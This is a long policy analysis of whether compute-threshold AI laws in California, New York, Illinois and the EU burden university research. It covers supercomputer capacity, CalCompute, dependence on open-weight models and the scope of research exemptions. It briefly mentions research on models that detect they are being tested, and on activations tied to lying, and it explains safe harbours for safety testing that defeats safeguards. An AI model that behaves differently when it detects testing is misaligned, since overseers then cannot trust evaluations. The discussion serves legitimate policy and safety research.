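The Commission assumed a utilisation (the share of peak speed reached) of 50%. That is high for a run on thousands of chips, which spend time exchanging data and recovering from faults. The figures for Apertus imply about 32%, so 35% is a fair assumption for a well-run academic project.

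A GH200 can perform about 9.89×10^14 operations per second at the precision most developers use for training. For JUPITER:

24,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 8.3×10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ 8.3×10^18 ≈ 1.2×10^7 seconds, or about 139 days

A run of 10^25 operations would take a tenth as long, about 14 days. The next table shows the same calculation for other machines, assuming that one project uses every chip.

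| Machine | Chips | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 14 days | 139 days |
| Alps | 10,750 | 31 days | 10 months |
| Isambard-AI | 5,450 | 2 months | 20 months |
| NAIRR pilot, all machines together | About 5,000 | 2 months | 22 months |

The NAIRR row is hypothetical because one training run could not efficiently use all of NAIRR's chips, which are in different buildings and belong to different owners. If every chip had trained models at 35% of peak throughout the pilot's first two and a half years, together they would have performed about 1.4×10^26 operations. One model at the American threshold would have taken most of that capacity, which NAIRR shared among all its users.

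If New York's Empire AI spent its whole $400 million budget on H100s at the price Khandelwal and colleagues give, it could buy about 12,300 of them. This is a rough upper limit, because it leaves nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. Those H100s would need nine months to perform 10^26 operations.

These times could fall, because newer chips are faster and some developers now do much of the arithmetic in training at lower precision, which roughly doubles the peak speed of a GH200. A team that got the full doubling could finish a 10^26-operation run on JUPITER in about 70 days, but it would still need the whole machine.

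### Whether a free run would pass the cost test

A university with a grant of machine time might pay nothing to train a model, but SB 1047 would still have counted the computing toward its $100 million cost threshold, at "average market prices of cloud compute".

At 35% of peak performance, 10^26 operations take about 80 million chip-hours. That would cost $160 million at the assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, so a university that trained such a model on a public machine would have met both the bill's compute and cost tests. The run would cost less than $100 million only if the market price fell below about $1.25 per chip-hour.

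A more efficient team would have been slightly more likely to stay outside the bill. At half of peak speed, the same run takes 56 million chip-hours and would cost $84 million at $1.50 per chip-hour. At 35% of peak speed, it would cost $120 million. Two universities could therefore have used the same amount of computation to train their models, and the bill would have covered only the one with less efficient software.

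Eight business and policy groups objected to this way of measuring cost in a letter to Governor Newsom, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They argued that the average price would be hard to determine because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. That complaint is reasonable for a training run near $100 million, but it would have mattered little to universities, whose runs cost far less.

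SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no cost test, so the market price makes no difference under either law. The RAISE Act has a separate exemption for Empire AI.

### What a single project receives

A 10^26-operation run on JUPITER would take 38% of the machine's year, or about five months, and nobody gives one academic project a national supercomputer for that long. Apertus is the best example of a very large allocation, and its 6 million chip-hours were about 6% of what Alps can provide in a year. EuroHPC and the German authorities each allocate part of JUPITER's time, so no single committee could easily approve such a run.

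In 2024 EuroHPC held a competition for European companies that wanted to train large language models, and gave each of the four winners about 2 million chip-hours on older machines. At 35% of peak, that is enough for fewer than 10^24 operations. Stanford reserved about 138,000 chip-hours on a university machine for PSI-32B. A 10^26-operation run needs nearly 600 times as many.

American national machines divide their time among many more people. ACCESS, the NSF programme through which researchers apply for time on them, has served more than 2,000 institutions, according to Allen and Taufer. Researchers can get a quick decision on a small request for a first project, while large requests go through competitive review. The NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators. If it had divided its capacity equally among them, each would have received enough for about 1.5×10^23 operations,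 or 1/660 of the American threshold. Many will have received less, since some wanted data, models or classroom accounts instead of large amounts of computing time.

The European threshold is different, because a run of 10^25 operations would take about 4% of JUPITER's capacity for a year, a smaller share than Apertus had of Alps. If a university consortium received the same share of JUPITER as the Swiss team had of Alps, it could train a model with about 1.7×10^25 operations, and European law would presume that the model posed a systemic risk. Such an allocation would not be unusual, since Switzerland gave its own best-supported project the same share.

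Li is therefore right that public investment can take a university over a compute threshold, but she was writing about SB 1047's threshold, which is much higher. A university would have needed a share of JUPITER six times as large as the Swiss team's share of Alps to cross that threshold.

### If governments build much larger machines

Public investment on the scale of the European Commission's planned "AI gigafactories" could make Li right about 10^26. The plans, announced in 2025, are for sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if those chips were no faster than a GH200, one site could perform 10^26 operations in 33 days. A project that got the same share of the site's year as Apertus got of its own machine's would reach about 7×10^25, and would pass 10^26 if the chips were twice as fast.

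Britain's planned twentyfold expansion would give its programme roughly the same capacity, although the government might spread it over several sites. A single machine of that size would also have been large enough to fall under SB 1047's separate rules for cluster operators. JUPITER's peak speed is only about a quarter of the minimum set by those rules.

Universities may not get that much time, for two reasons. The Commission wants private investors to help pay for the gigafactories, and those investors will expect companies to use the machines. A larger public machine also attracts more applicants, so its biggest project may receive a smaller share than Apertus did. Still, a public project could realistically exceed 10^26 operations if governments build these machines and give even one research consortium priority, which is the kind of policy change Li's "if" referred to.

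The United States has made no comparable commitment through NAIRR. If NSF had allowed the operations centre to spend its entire $35 million on renting chips at two dollars an hour each, the chips would have performed about 2×10^25 operations over five years. That is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

### Who uses the national machines

Academics mostly want computing for thousands of small experiments rather than a few very large models. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises two days of discussion among AI researchers and computing specialists, who noted that students do much of academic AI research, in pieces small enough to publish separately. Many projects need a small or medium amount of computing, and only a few need a great deal.

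According to the same report, the managers of large computers tend to see it differently. They weight AI by usage, so they pay most attention to large training runs, which use the most hours. A manager who wants to show that a new machine is busy may therefore prefer one very large model to 500 modest projects, even if most researchers would not. The participants also named training large models as one of ten kinds of work for which academics immediately needed large-scale resources. The others included testing new designs, comparing methods, fine-tuning, and analysing models that someone else had trained.

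Many academics avoid national machines altogether. Gil and Jha give several reasons:

- AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, and a shared queue may not run their experiments in time.
- Applicants must explain in advance what they will do and what they expect to find, which is hard for exploratory work.
- Moving software from a laboratory's own computers to a national machine takes effort that students often think is not worthwhile.
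- Some researchers do not know that the machines are available to them.

As a result, many groups buy a few chips and leave graduate students to maintain them. The participants thought this wasted the students' time and limited research, because professors choose questions their own equipment can handle. More public computing would not fix this by itself, but NAIRR's operations centre is more likely to help because its budget is for training, support and a common portal.

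Use of the national machines is also concentrated. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, 71% of users came from R1 universities, the American universities with the most research activity, and that these researchers used about three-quarters of the computing time. The figures cover all the sciences and predate the NAIRR pilot, so they are only an indirect guide to who would train large AI models. But they suggest that universities that already have money and technical staff would get most of any new capacity.

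Large awards can increase this advantage. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer think such deadlines may favour institutions that already have teams, partners and administrators. Any American university that public investment took over a threshold would probably be one of these, and could afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than most. Li's concern for the weakest institutions applies much less to the few that might cross a threshold.

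The programmes are also less secure than a permanent law. The NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027, and Allen and Taufer say the arrangements for both ACCESS and NAIRR are in transition.

### CalCompute from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 was unusual in combining a computing programme for researchers with the rules they objected to. An earlier text of the bill would have required California's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the CalCompute cluster itself.

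A later text only set up a consortium within the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's administration, to write a framework for such a cluster. The agency would have sent the framework to the Legislature by 1 January 2026 if the Legislature had funded the work.

The groups that signed the R Street letter complained that legislators had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study" which might "never see the light of day". They opposed the bill for other reasons and probably would not have supported it to get a computing cluster. But they described the later text accurately, since it provided for a report and not for the computing time that might have led researchers to accept the bill's burdens.

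The California Legislature kept this smaller version in SB 53. The consortium has 14 members: four from universities and national laboratories, four technical experts, three from labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Its report must estimate CalCompute's cost, suggest funding sources and recommend how to choose users and projects. The cluster must be a "fully owned and hosted" platform with its own expert staff, and must be established within the University of California if possible. The consortium must deliver the report by 1 January 2027 and will then dissolve.

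None of this takes effect unless the state appropriates money for it, which it has not done. CalCompute was dropped from the budget during a review in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium with the agency's approval. The consortium includes researchers from seven Californian universities, some of them members of the Stanford institute that Li co-founded, and plans to publish a report by the same deadline.

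That report's legal standing is uncertain. The UC CalCompute Coalition says that the official consortium cannot exist until the Legislature funds it, and SB 53 gives legislative leaders six of the 14 appointments. The group at work in late 2026 is therefore probably a volunteer substitute for the official consortium. Its survey of California's computers could still help legislators, but it cannot commit the state to buying any.

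CalCompute's prospects improved a little in November. An expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended a publicly owned cluster, paid for by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent auditors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Neither the panel's recommendation nor Becerra's support appropriates any money for it.

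Developers would also have to spend a great deal on auditing for a surcharge to pay for a very large machine. At a rate of 10%, for example, they would need to pay auditors $1.6 billion to raise the $160 million that one 10^26-operation run would cost. The panel mainly wanted researchers to use the cluster to test advanced models, check safety measures and look for security flaws, which usually takes far less computing than training such a model. A CalCompute built on this plan could be valuable to academics without bringing any of them near a threshold.

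### Whether public computing compensates researchers

Supporters of CalCompute present it as a remedy for an imbalance that existed before any of these laws. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes a 2024 *Washington Post* report that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 GPUs for all its work, while Meta planned to acquire 350,000. It also quotes Li, who agreed with SB 53's supporters about the problem, as saying that the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent".

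A law that gives universities computing power arguably makes up for any harm it does them. A research group that loses a little because of new rules but gains a thousand GPUs is better off overall. This argument has some merit, and a legislator who cares about the total amount of good research should take it seriously. It has failed so far in California because SB 53's duties have applied since January 2026, while CalCompute has no money.

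Even a funded cluster would help with some harms much more than others. If companies stopped releasing the weights of their largest models, researchers with a public machine could train replacements for smaller ones, but not for models like Grok 4, which would take JUPITER nearly two years to train. A group that wants to study how a large model works needs both the weights and enough chips to run it, so extra chips are less useful to that group if the weights are no longer available.

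A public programme might still obtain access on researchers' behalf. The NAIRR pilot has more than 25 private partners, according to NSF, and the operations centre is meant to bring models as well as computers into the programme. A national body could negotiate with a company more effectively than one professor. But access on a company's terms has limits. Gil and Jha point out that researchers who can use a model only through a paid online service do not have the model itself, which restricts their experiments.

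The other harm Li predicted was the cost of compliance for a university that trained a very large model. Free computing would not cover audits or safety staff. However, a team could hardly get the 80 million chip-hours of public computing needed for a 10^26-operation run without a formal application, so the funder would know about the run long before it started. The funder could require a safety protocol as a condition of the award and include its cost in the grant, or the supercomputer's staff could provide safety testing for every project that used the machine. Spending $5 million on compliance would add about 3% to the run's $160 million price.

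## Does academic research depend on open-weight models that the rules might discourage?

Much academic research depends on open-weight models. In the first half of 2026, about 72% of papers that used language models used at least one open-weight model. It is much less clear that compute-triggered rules would reduce the supply of these models. The leading open-weight models with published compute estimates are far below the American thresholds, and researchers now choose Chinese open-weight models more often than American ones.

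Several opponents of SB 1047 argued that the bill would hurt research without regulating a single university. Their argument has five steps:

1. Much academic work needs a model's weights as well as its answers.
2. Universities cannot train comparable models themselves.
3. Researchers therefore rely on companies to supply the weights.
4. Legal duties or liability lead companies to release fewer models.
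5. Research suffers, although no university has any duties under the law.

The argument also assumes that researchers could not make do with older models, smaller models or supervised access to closed ones.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* addressed an early draft of the bill. It said open models had been essential to safety research and interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output), so limiting future releases could hold both fields back. The AI Alliance added that the cost of compliance might be enough to discourage a company from releasing its weights.

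### How often papers use open-weight models

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) is the largest count of language model use in research. Dunivin used software to find model names in 21 million full-text articles, then used trained classifiers to separate models used in the research from those only mentioned. Dunivin also removed statements about using ChatGPT to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

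The table gives the share of papers from the first half of 2026 that used each open-weight model family. Dunivin separates papers that used one model family from those that used several. Researchers who compare many models tend to include open ones for breadth, so the single-family papers are better evidence of what researchers choose when they need one model.

| Model family | Developer | Single-family papers | Multi-family papers |
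|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta (US) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral (France) | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI (US) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | Moonshot (China) | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | | 44.0% | 87.2% |

OpenAI's GPT models, nearly all of them closed, still had 44.2% of single-family papers, but their share had been 80.9% in 2023.

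*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found even heavier use of open models. In about half a million papers that cited large pretrained models of any kind, 78% of the models that scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. The figure is higher than Dunivin's mainly because it includes image-recognition models, which made up 62% of all use and are usually free to download. Use of closed models grew much faster from a small base, at 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24% for open ones. Dunivin's later figures suggest that open language models have since regained share, rising from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026 among single-family papers with known affiliations.

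These counts show that researchers use open-weight models, but not that they need them. A researcher may pick Qwen because it is free or works well in Chinese, and might lose little by paying for a closed model instead. Dunivin could not identify researchers' motives and warns against reading the trend as a turn towards open science. Whether a researcher needs the weights depends on the research question.

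### What weights allow that a paid interface does not

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examined this question by type of research and concluded that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating, comparing or explaining language models.

Research on hosted models can be hard to replicate because a company can withdraw a model or change it without telling anyone. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study of how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised prime numbers, in which performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since become unavailable, so nobody can repeat that part of the experiment. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file, although differences in hardware and software can still affect its output.

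A hosted product also contains more than the model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and an outsider who sees only the final text can't tell which part produced a result. For example, a chatbot that does arithmetic well may be using a calculator.

Some experiments need the probabilities a model gives to answers it did not choose. In one example, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something. Leaves are an unusual filling but would work, while water would not. Researchers can test whether a model reflects this difference by comparing the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water", even if its first choice would have been "clothes". Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that lets users look up the probability of a word they specify.

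Interpretability researchers need still more access because they study activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. They can look for activations that go with a behaviour such as lying, change them, and see whether the behaviour changes. Michaelov and colleagues found no closed model with accessible activations, so this work requires either the weights or a service that runs the model and returns the activations.

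Weights also let researchers fine-tune a model on their own data. According to Trišović and colleagues, 40% of adoptions of open models involved this kind of customisation, compared with 18% for closed models. Researchers can fine-tune some closed models because companies sell this service through an interface.

### Research that also needs the training data

Most open-weight models are released without their training data or training code. Without these, researchers cannot do controlled retraining, which means training the same model twice with one difference, such as leaving out all the medical text, and comparing the results. Having only the weights also makes it hard to trace a behaviour to the documents that caused it, or to check whether a model had already seen a test's questions.

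Researchers need fully open models for this work, whose developers also publish the data, the code and usually checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Michaelov and colleagues give Pythia, Olmo and SmolLM as examples. The table summarises which kinds of access suit which questions, largely following their analysis.

| Research question | Paid text interface | Open weights | Fully open model |
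|---|---|---|---|
| Can any AI system do this task? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will another group get the same result in three years? | Only if the company keeps that version available | Yes, with similar hardware and software | Yes, with similar hardware and software |
| How probable was an answer that the model did not give? | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Which activations produce a behaviour? | No | Sometimes | More often |
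| Which training data produced a behaviour? | No | Rarely | Often |

Compute-triggered rules are least likely to threaten the fully open models, which are far below the American threshold and which developers publish mainly so that others can study them. The indirect argument is therefore about large company models such as Qwen and Llama, which researchers can run, modify and inspect but cannot retrain from scratch.

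### Whether universities could train replacements

Universities can match these companies in the compute used for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2×10^24 operations and Kimi K2.5 used 5.8×10^24, both less than the Swiss universities used for Apertus. It also lists Tsinghua University as a co-developer of GLM-4.6, an open-weight model trained with about 4.4×10^24 operations. A run of 5×10^24 operations would cost about $5.6 million at two dollars per chip-hour, using the Commission's assumptions about chip efficiency.

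Besides the final run, however, a developer also has to pay for failed experiments, data, engineers and the long further training that teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. It then has to repeat the work within months because competitors' models improve. Researchers' choices suggest that universities have not kept up. In Dunivin's count, all open-weight families outside the seven in the first table, including those from academic laboratories, together accounted for 7.0% of single-family papers, less than a third of Qwen's share.

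If companies stopped releasing weights, universities could replace some of the supply of open-weight models, but probably not all of it. A public programme that tried to replace all of it would have less money left for experiments on the models.

### Whether research needs the newest and largest models

A law that affects only the largest new models does little harm to research that can use small or old ones. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than one billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, a model with one billion parameters would have to train on about 17 quadrillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 400 times the size of the largest datasets mentioned earlier.

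Scientists also use old models. In every field, the models used were on average at least three years old when a paper appeared, and in physics the average was six. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) follows 62 language models, each with at least three years of recorded scientific use. Weights already public will not disappear if a new law discourages future releases, so many research groups would not notice the change for years. They might notice sooner than the older averages suggest if newer language models fall out of scientific use faster, as that paper's title implies.

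But researchers may use small models because they can't run larger ones, and their work may suffer as a result. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after accounting for field and year. They call this evidence suggestive. Rich laboratories can afford both larger models and more ambitious projects, so the association doesn't show that larger models caused the extra citations.

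Some research needs recent and capable models. Researchers studying whether a model can find security flaws, plan over many steps or detect that it is being tested need one that can plausibly do these things. Results from smaller models may not carry over, because abilities and internal structure can change abruptly in ways nobody predicted. R Street's coalition was worried about this kind of safety research, which is a small part of science but important for AI policy.

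Researchers who need capable models currently don't have to wait long for open ones. Epoch AI's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The lag is longer in some areas, such as cyber capabilities, where an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that faulty hosting may make open models look worse on private tests.

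Even an eight-month lag is short compared with a doctoral degree. If companies stopped releasing capable models, the lag would grow every month, and researchers who study the latest abilities would be affected first. They also work on the models that are riskiest to release. Epoch AI's researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Security researchers and criminals can both download such a model and learn a great deal from it.

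### Whether the thresholds reach the models that researchers use

Kimi K2.5 used the most training compute of the recent open-weight models for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. Its total was about 58% of the European systemic-risk threshold and less than 6% of the American one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used slightly less, about 4.9×10^24 operations. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have required a transparency report, safety protocol or audit for these models. Some stronger models from the spring of 2026, such as Kimi K2.6, have no estimate and may have used more.

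In 2024, the AI Alliance conceded that no open model had reached 10^26 operations but argued that the bill seemed intended to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". By January 2026, open models had passed that level by a wide margin without coming near the threshold, which weakens the Alliance's prediction. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 that month, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 129. However, the Alliance was criticising a draft that also covered models with similar performance to a 10^26-operation model, which might have included Kimi K2.5. Legislators removed that test before the bill passed.

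A fixed threshold will cover more models over time. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Some will probably be models that companies would otherwise release openly. The indirect argument is therefore stronger as a warning about the end of the decade than as a description of 2024 or 2026. Regular updates to the threshold would weaken the argument further.

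How much a law discourages release also depends on the duties it imposes. SB 1047's rules on modified copies gave developers a reason to keep weights private. Its final shutdown rule did not cover copies outside their control, however, and supporters argued that a careful developer could still release a model's weights. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, whether the model is open or closed. A company that must write a transparency report even for a closed model avoids little work by withholding the weights.

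The European Union's systemic-risk threshold gives companies more reason to withhold model weights, because open models above it lose their partial exemption from the AI Act's requirements. Alibaba's releases are consistent with this incentive. It published the weights of a Qwen3 model trained with about 4.8×10^24 operations but offered only paid access to Qwen3-Max, whose training compute Epoch AI very tentatively estimates at 1.5×10^25 operations. But a company that wants customers to pay for its best model would make the same choice without the Act.

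### How much of the supply comes from China

Chinese models made up about 61% of the open-weight choices in Dunivin's single-family papers. The three American families in the table made up about 25%, and Llama's share had fallen since 2025. Other users have also shifted toward Chinese models. OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that its five most-used models in July were all Chinese and open-weight.

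Chinese companies have reasons unrelated to California law for releasing weights. American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips, and an expert quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* said this makes open release more attractive, because other companies can then run the models on their own computers. California could apply its rules to a Chinese company that did business in the state, but it would struggle to collect a fine from one with no staff or property there.

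European transparency rules do not seem to have stopped Chinese releases so far either. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a required training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models.

Chinese open-weight models protect researchers outside China less well. Dunivin estimated which models researchers chose in 2026, after adjusting for date and field. Papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight family 37.1% of the time and another open-weight family 15.0% of the time. For papers with no visible link to China, the figures were 9.2% and 18.5%. Two-thirds of the open-weight use in this second group involved models from outside China, which American and European rules can affect more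 easily. These estimates are rough, because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about half of the papers that used Qwen.

Researchers who lost access to new American models could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek for many purposes. They would then depend on a few Chinese companies, which could also stop releasing weights. A group whose funder forbids Chinese software could not switch, and switching would not help a group that wants to study how American companies train their models.

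### Whether companies have withheld models because of the rules

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026 and found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union. It attributed most of these cases to data protection law and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but its data end before the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Causation is hard to show because companies rarely explain why they kept a model closed, and nobody can observe what they would have released without the law.

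### Supervised access and protection for independent testing

A company could let outside researchers study a closed model without giving them the weights. Researchers would send experiments to the company's computers and receive the results, including probabilities and activations where the work required them. Services for open-weight models already use the technology this would require. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which the NSF supports, gives American researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models that they could not run themselves, and Europe has a similar service.

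A company's access programme for researchers would have to meet several conditions to replace open weights for most purposes. It would have to keep each version available for years and let researchers switch off filters and hidden instructions. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let users choose an exact version and gave assurances that it would stay available. Researchers would also need permission to fine-tune the model and to publish unflattering results. An outside body would have to choose the projects, because a company that decides who gets access can turn away its critics.

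Even governments have struggled to get access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model but had not yet discussed access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Commission has had legal powers to inspect models since August, as Stan reported, but a professor has no such powers and much less bargaining strength.

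Legal protection for independent testing, often called a safe harbour, deals with a different problem. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, which many safety tests involve. Researchers who run such tests could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour would stop the company from retaliating against people who test in good faith, protect users' data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing.

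This protection would help most with research on the products people use. Someone studying whether ChatGPT gives harmful advice to teenagers needs to test ChatGPT itself, including its hidden instructions and filters, and can't use Qwen's weights as a substitute. But a safe harbour would not give researchers access to activations or fixed model versions, or a right to an account, so it would not help interpretability researchers.

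Supervised access could replace more of what open weights provide, but the company has to pay for computers and staff, and someone has to check that experiments do not reveal the weights or help an attacker. A student with a downloaded model can try twenty ideas in an afternoon without asking anyone, even if none of them work. An application process would probably suit a few large, planned studies of the most dangerous models much better than such quick, informal experiments.

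## Which laws exempt research, and where do the exemptions stop?

California, New York and Illinois all have compute-triggered laws, but only New York's explicitly exempts universities. The exemption covers academic research on AI models at institutions in the state. The European Union exempts research based on its purpose and stage, regardless of who does it, but much of that protection ends when a developer releases the model. Public universities may also fall outside the state laws, because New York's and Illinois's apply only to nongovernmental bodies and it is unclear whether California's covers them.

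Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law, the newest of the three, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It has the same 10^26-operation threshold as the other two.

| Rule | Exemption for research | Public universities | Where the exemption stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | Probably outside | – |
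| SB 53 (California) | None | Unclear | – |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Colleges and universities in New York, for academic research on AI models; Empire AI | Probably outside | Work other than research; institutions elsewhere |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Probably outside | – |
| EU AI Act | Models solely for scientific research; all research before release | Inside | A second purpose; placing the model on the market |

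### New York's university exemption

The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), excluded accredited colleges and universities, wherever they were located, from its definition of a large developer "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) moved the exemption to a separate section and narrowed it to institutions "in New York state" and research "regarding artificial intelligence models".

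The location requirement has odd results because the Act applies to any model developed, deployed or operated in New York, wherever the developer is based. Columbia University could train and study a very large model under the exemption, but Stanford would have no exemption for the same research once its model was running in New York. Lawyers' summaries of the exemption differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* does not mention location, while National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) limits the exemption to New York institutions, which is closer to the text. A university based elsewhere with a campus in New York City might still claim the exemption, since the Act does not explain how much of an institution has to be in the state.

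The subject requirement could exclude scientists who use AI to study something else. Computer scientists who train a model to learn how such models work easily meet it, but a court might not accept that biologists who train one to design proteins are doing research "regarding" models. The biologists may not need the exemption, though, because all three state laws cover only foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences probably falls outside that definition at any size. SB 1047 had no such condition and would have covered any AI model that met its compute and cost tests.

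The words "to the extent" limit the exemption to some of a university's activities. Its research would be exempt, but selling chatbot subscriptions or using the model to treat patients in its hospital would not be. The Act does not settle whether publishing the model's weights is exempt, which is the question a university would most need answered. Academics usually regard publication as part of research, and other scientists can't properly check a result without the model behind it. But anyone can download a public model for any purpose, so the state's attorney general could argue that distributing it is a separate activity.

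The exemption mainly benefits private universities such as Columbia and Cornell. The Act imposes its duties on a "person", which it defines with the same list of nongovernmental bodies that SB 1047 used. The State University of New York is a public institution, so it is probably not a "person" under the Act.

Empire AI has a broader exemption, which applies even when it isn't doing research. The exemption covers the consortium and its institute but does not mention members. A member university that trains a model on Empire AI's machines would be safer relying on the university exemption, and a member that isn't a college might have neither exemption.

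### The missing clause on transferred models

Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. A company that acquired a university's model this way would therefore have had to comply, even though the university was exempt.

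The 2026 amendment repealed the earlier article, including this clause, and replaced it. A frontier developer is now someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Read literally, this definition does not cover a company that buys a finished model. The new text mentions a change of ownership only as an event that requires a large frontier developer to renew the disclosure statement it files with the state.

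The amendment might still expose the buyer to a fine of $1,000 a day, because it allows that fine for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the Act does not define a large frontier model, and only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so a court would probably apply the fine only to them.

Restoring the old clause word for word would not solve the problem. The clause applied only if the seller kept no rights, and universities that license inventions to companies usually keep the right to use them in their own research. A university that kept such a right would have remained the exempt developer, and the company would still have had no duties.

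### California, Illinois and the revenue test

Neither SB 53 nor Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a clause exempting universities. The Illinois act defines a "person" much as New York's law does, so Northwestern University and the University of Chicago, both private, fit the definition, while the University of Illinois probably does not.

SB 53, in the copy that AGORA publishes, does not define "person" for frontier developers. A private university is a person in ordinary legal usage. Courts are often reluctant to read general words as including the state, which would help the University of California. But California's legislators had limited the word to nongovernmental bodies in SB 1047 a year earlier, so one could argue that they deliberately omitted the limit from SB 53. The University of California's position is even less certain under SB 53 than it was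 under SB 1047.

All three states impose most of their duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is an organisation that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
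|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Public safety framework | No | Yes, from 2028 in Illinois |
| Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
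| Registration and a share of the state's costs (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit (Illinois) | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Civil penalties for breaking the reporting and safety duties | No | Yes |

The revenue test misclassifies rich universities. The laws count gross revenue, and they don't limit it to AI sales or exclude tuition, research grants or hospital income. Large private research universities take in billions of dollars a year, so Stanford would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold. A startup that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing would not be one, because investment is not revenue in ordinary accounting.

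California's legislators wanted to track the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A revenue test is a reasonable way to do that, but revenue is a poor measure of what a university can spend on AI compliance. Much of a university's money is restricted, so a computer science project can't pay its lawyers from a gift to the medical school. Stanford could argue that gifts and restricted grants are not revenue, but its affiliates include a hospital system, so it would almost certainly exceed $500 million even without them.

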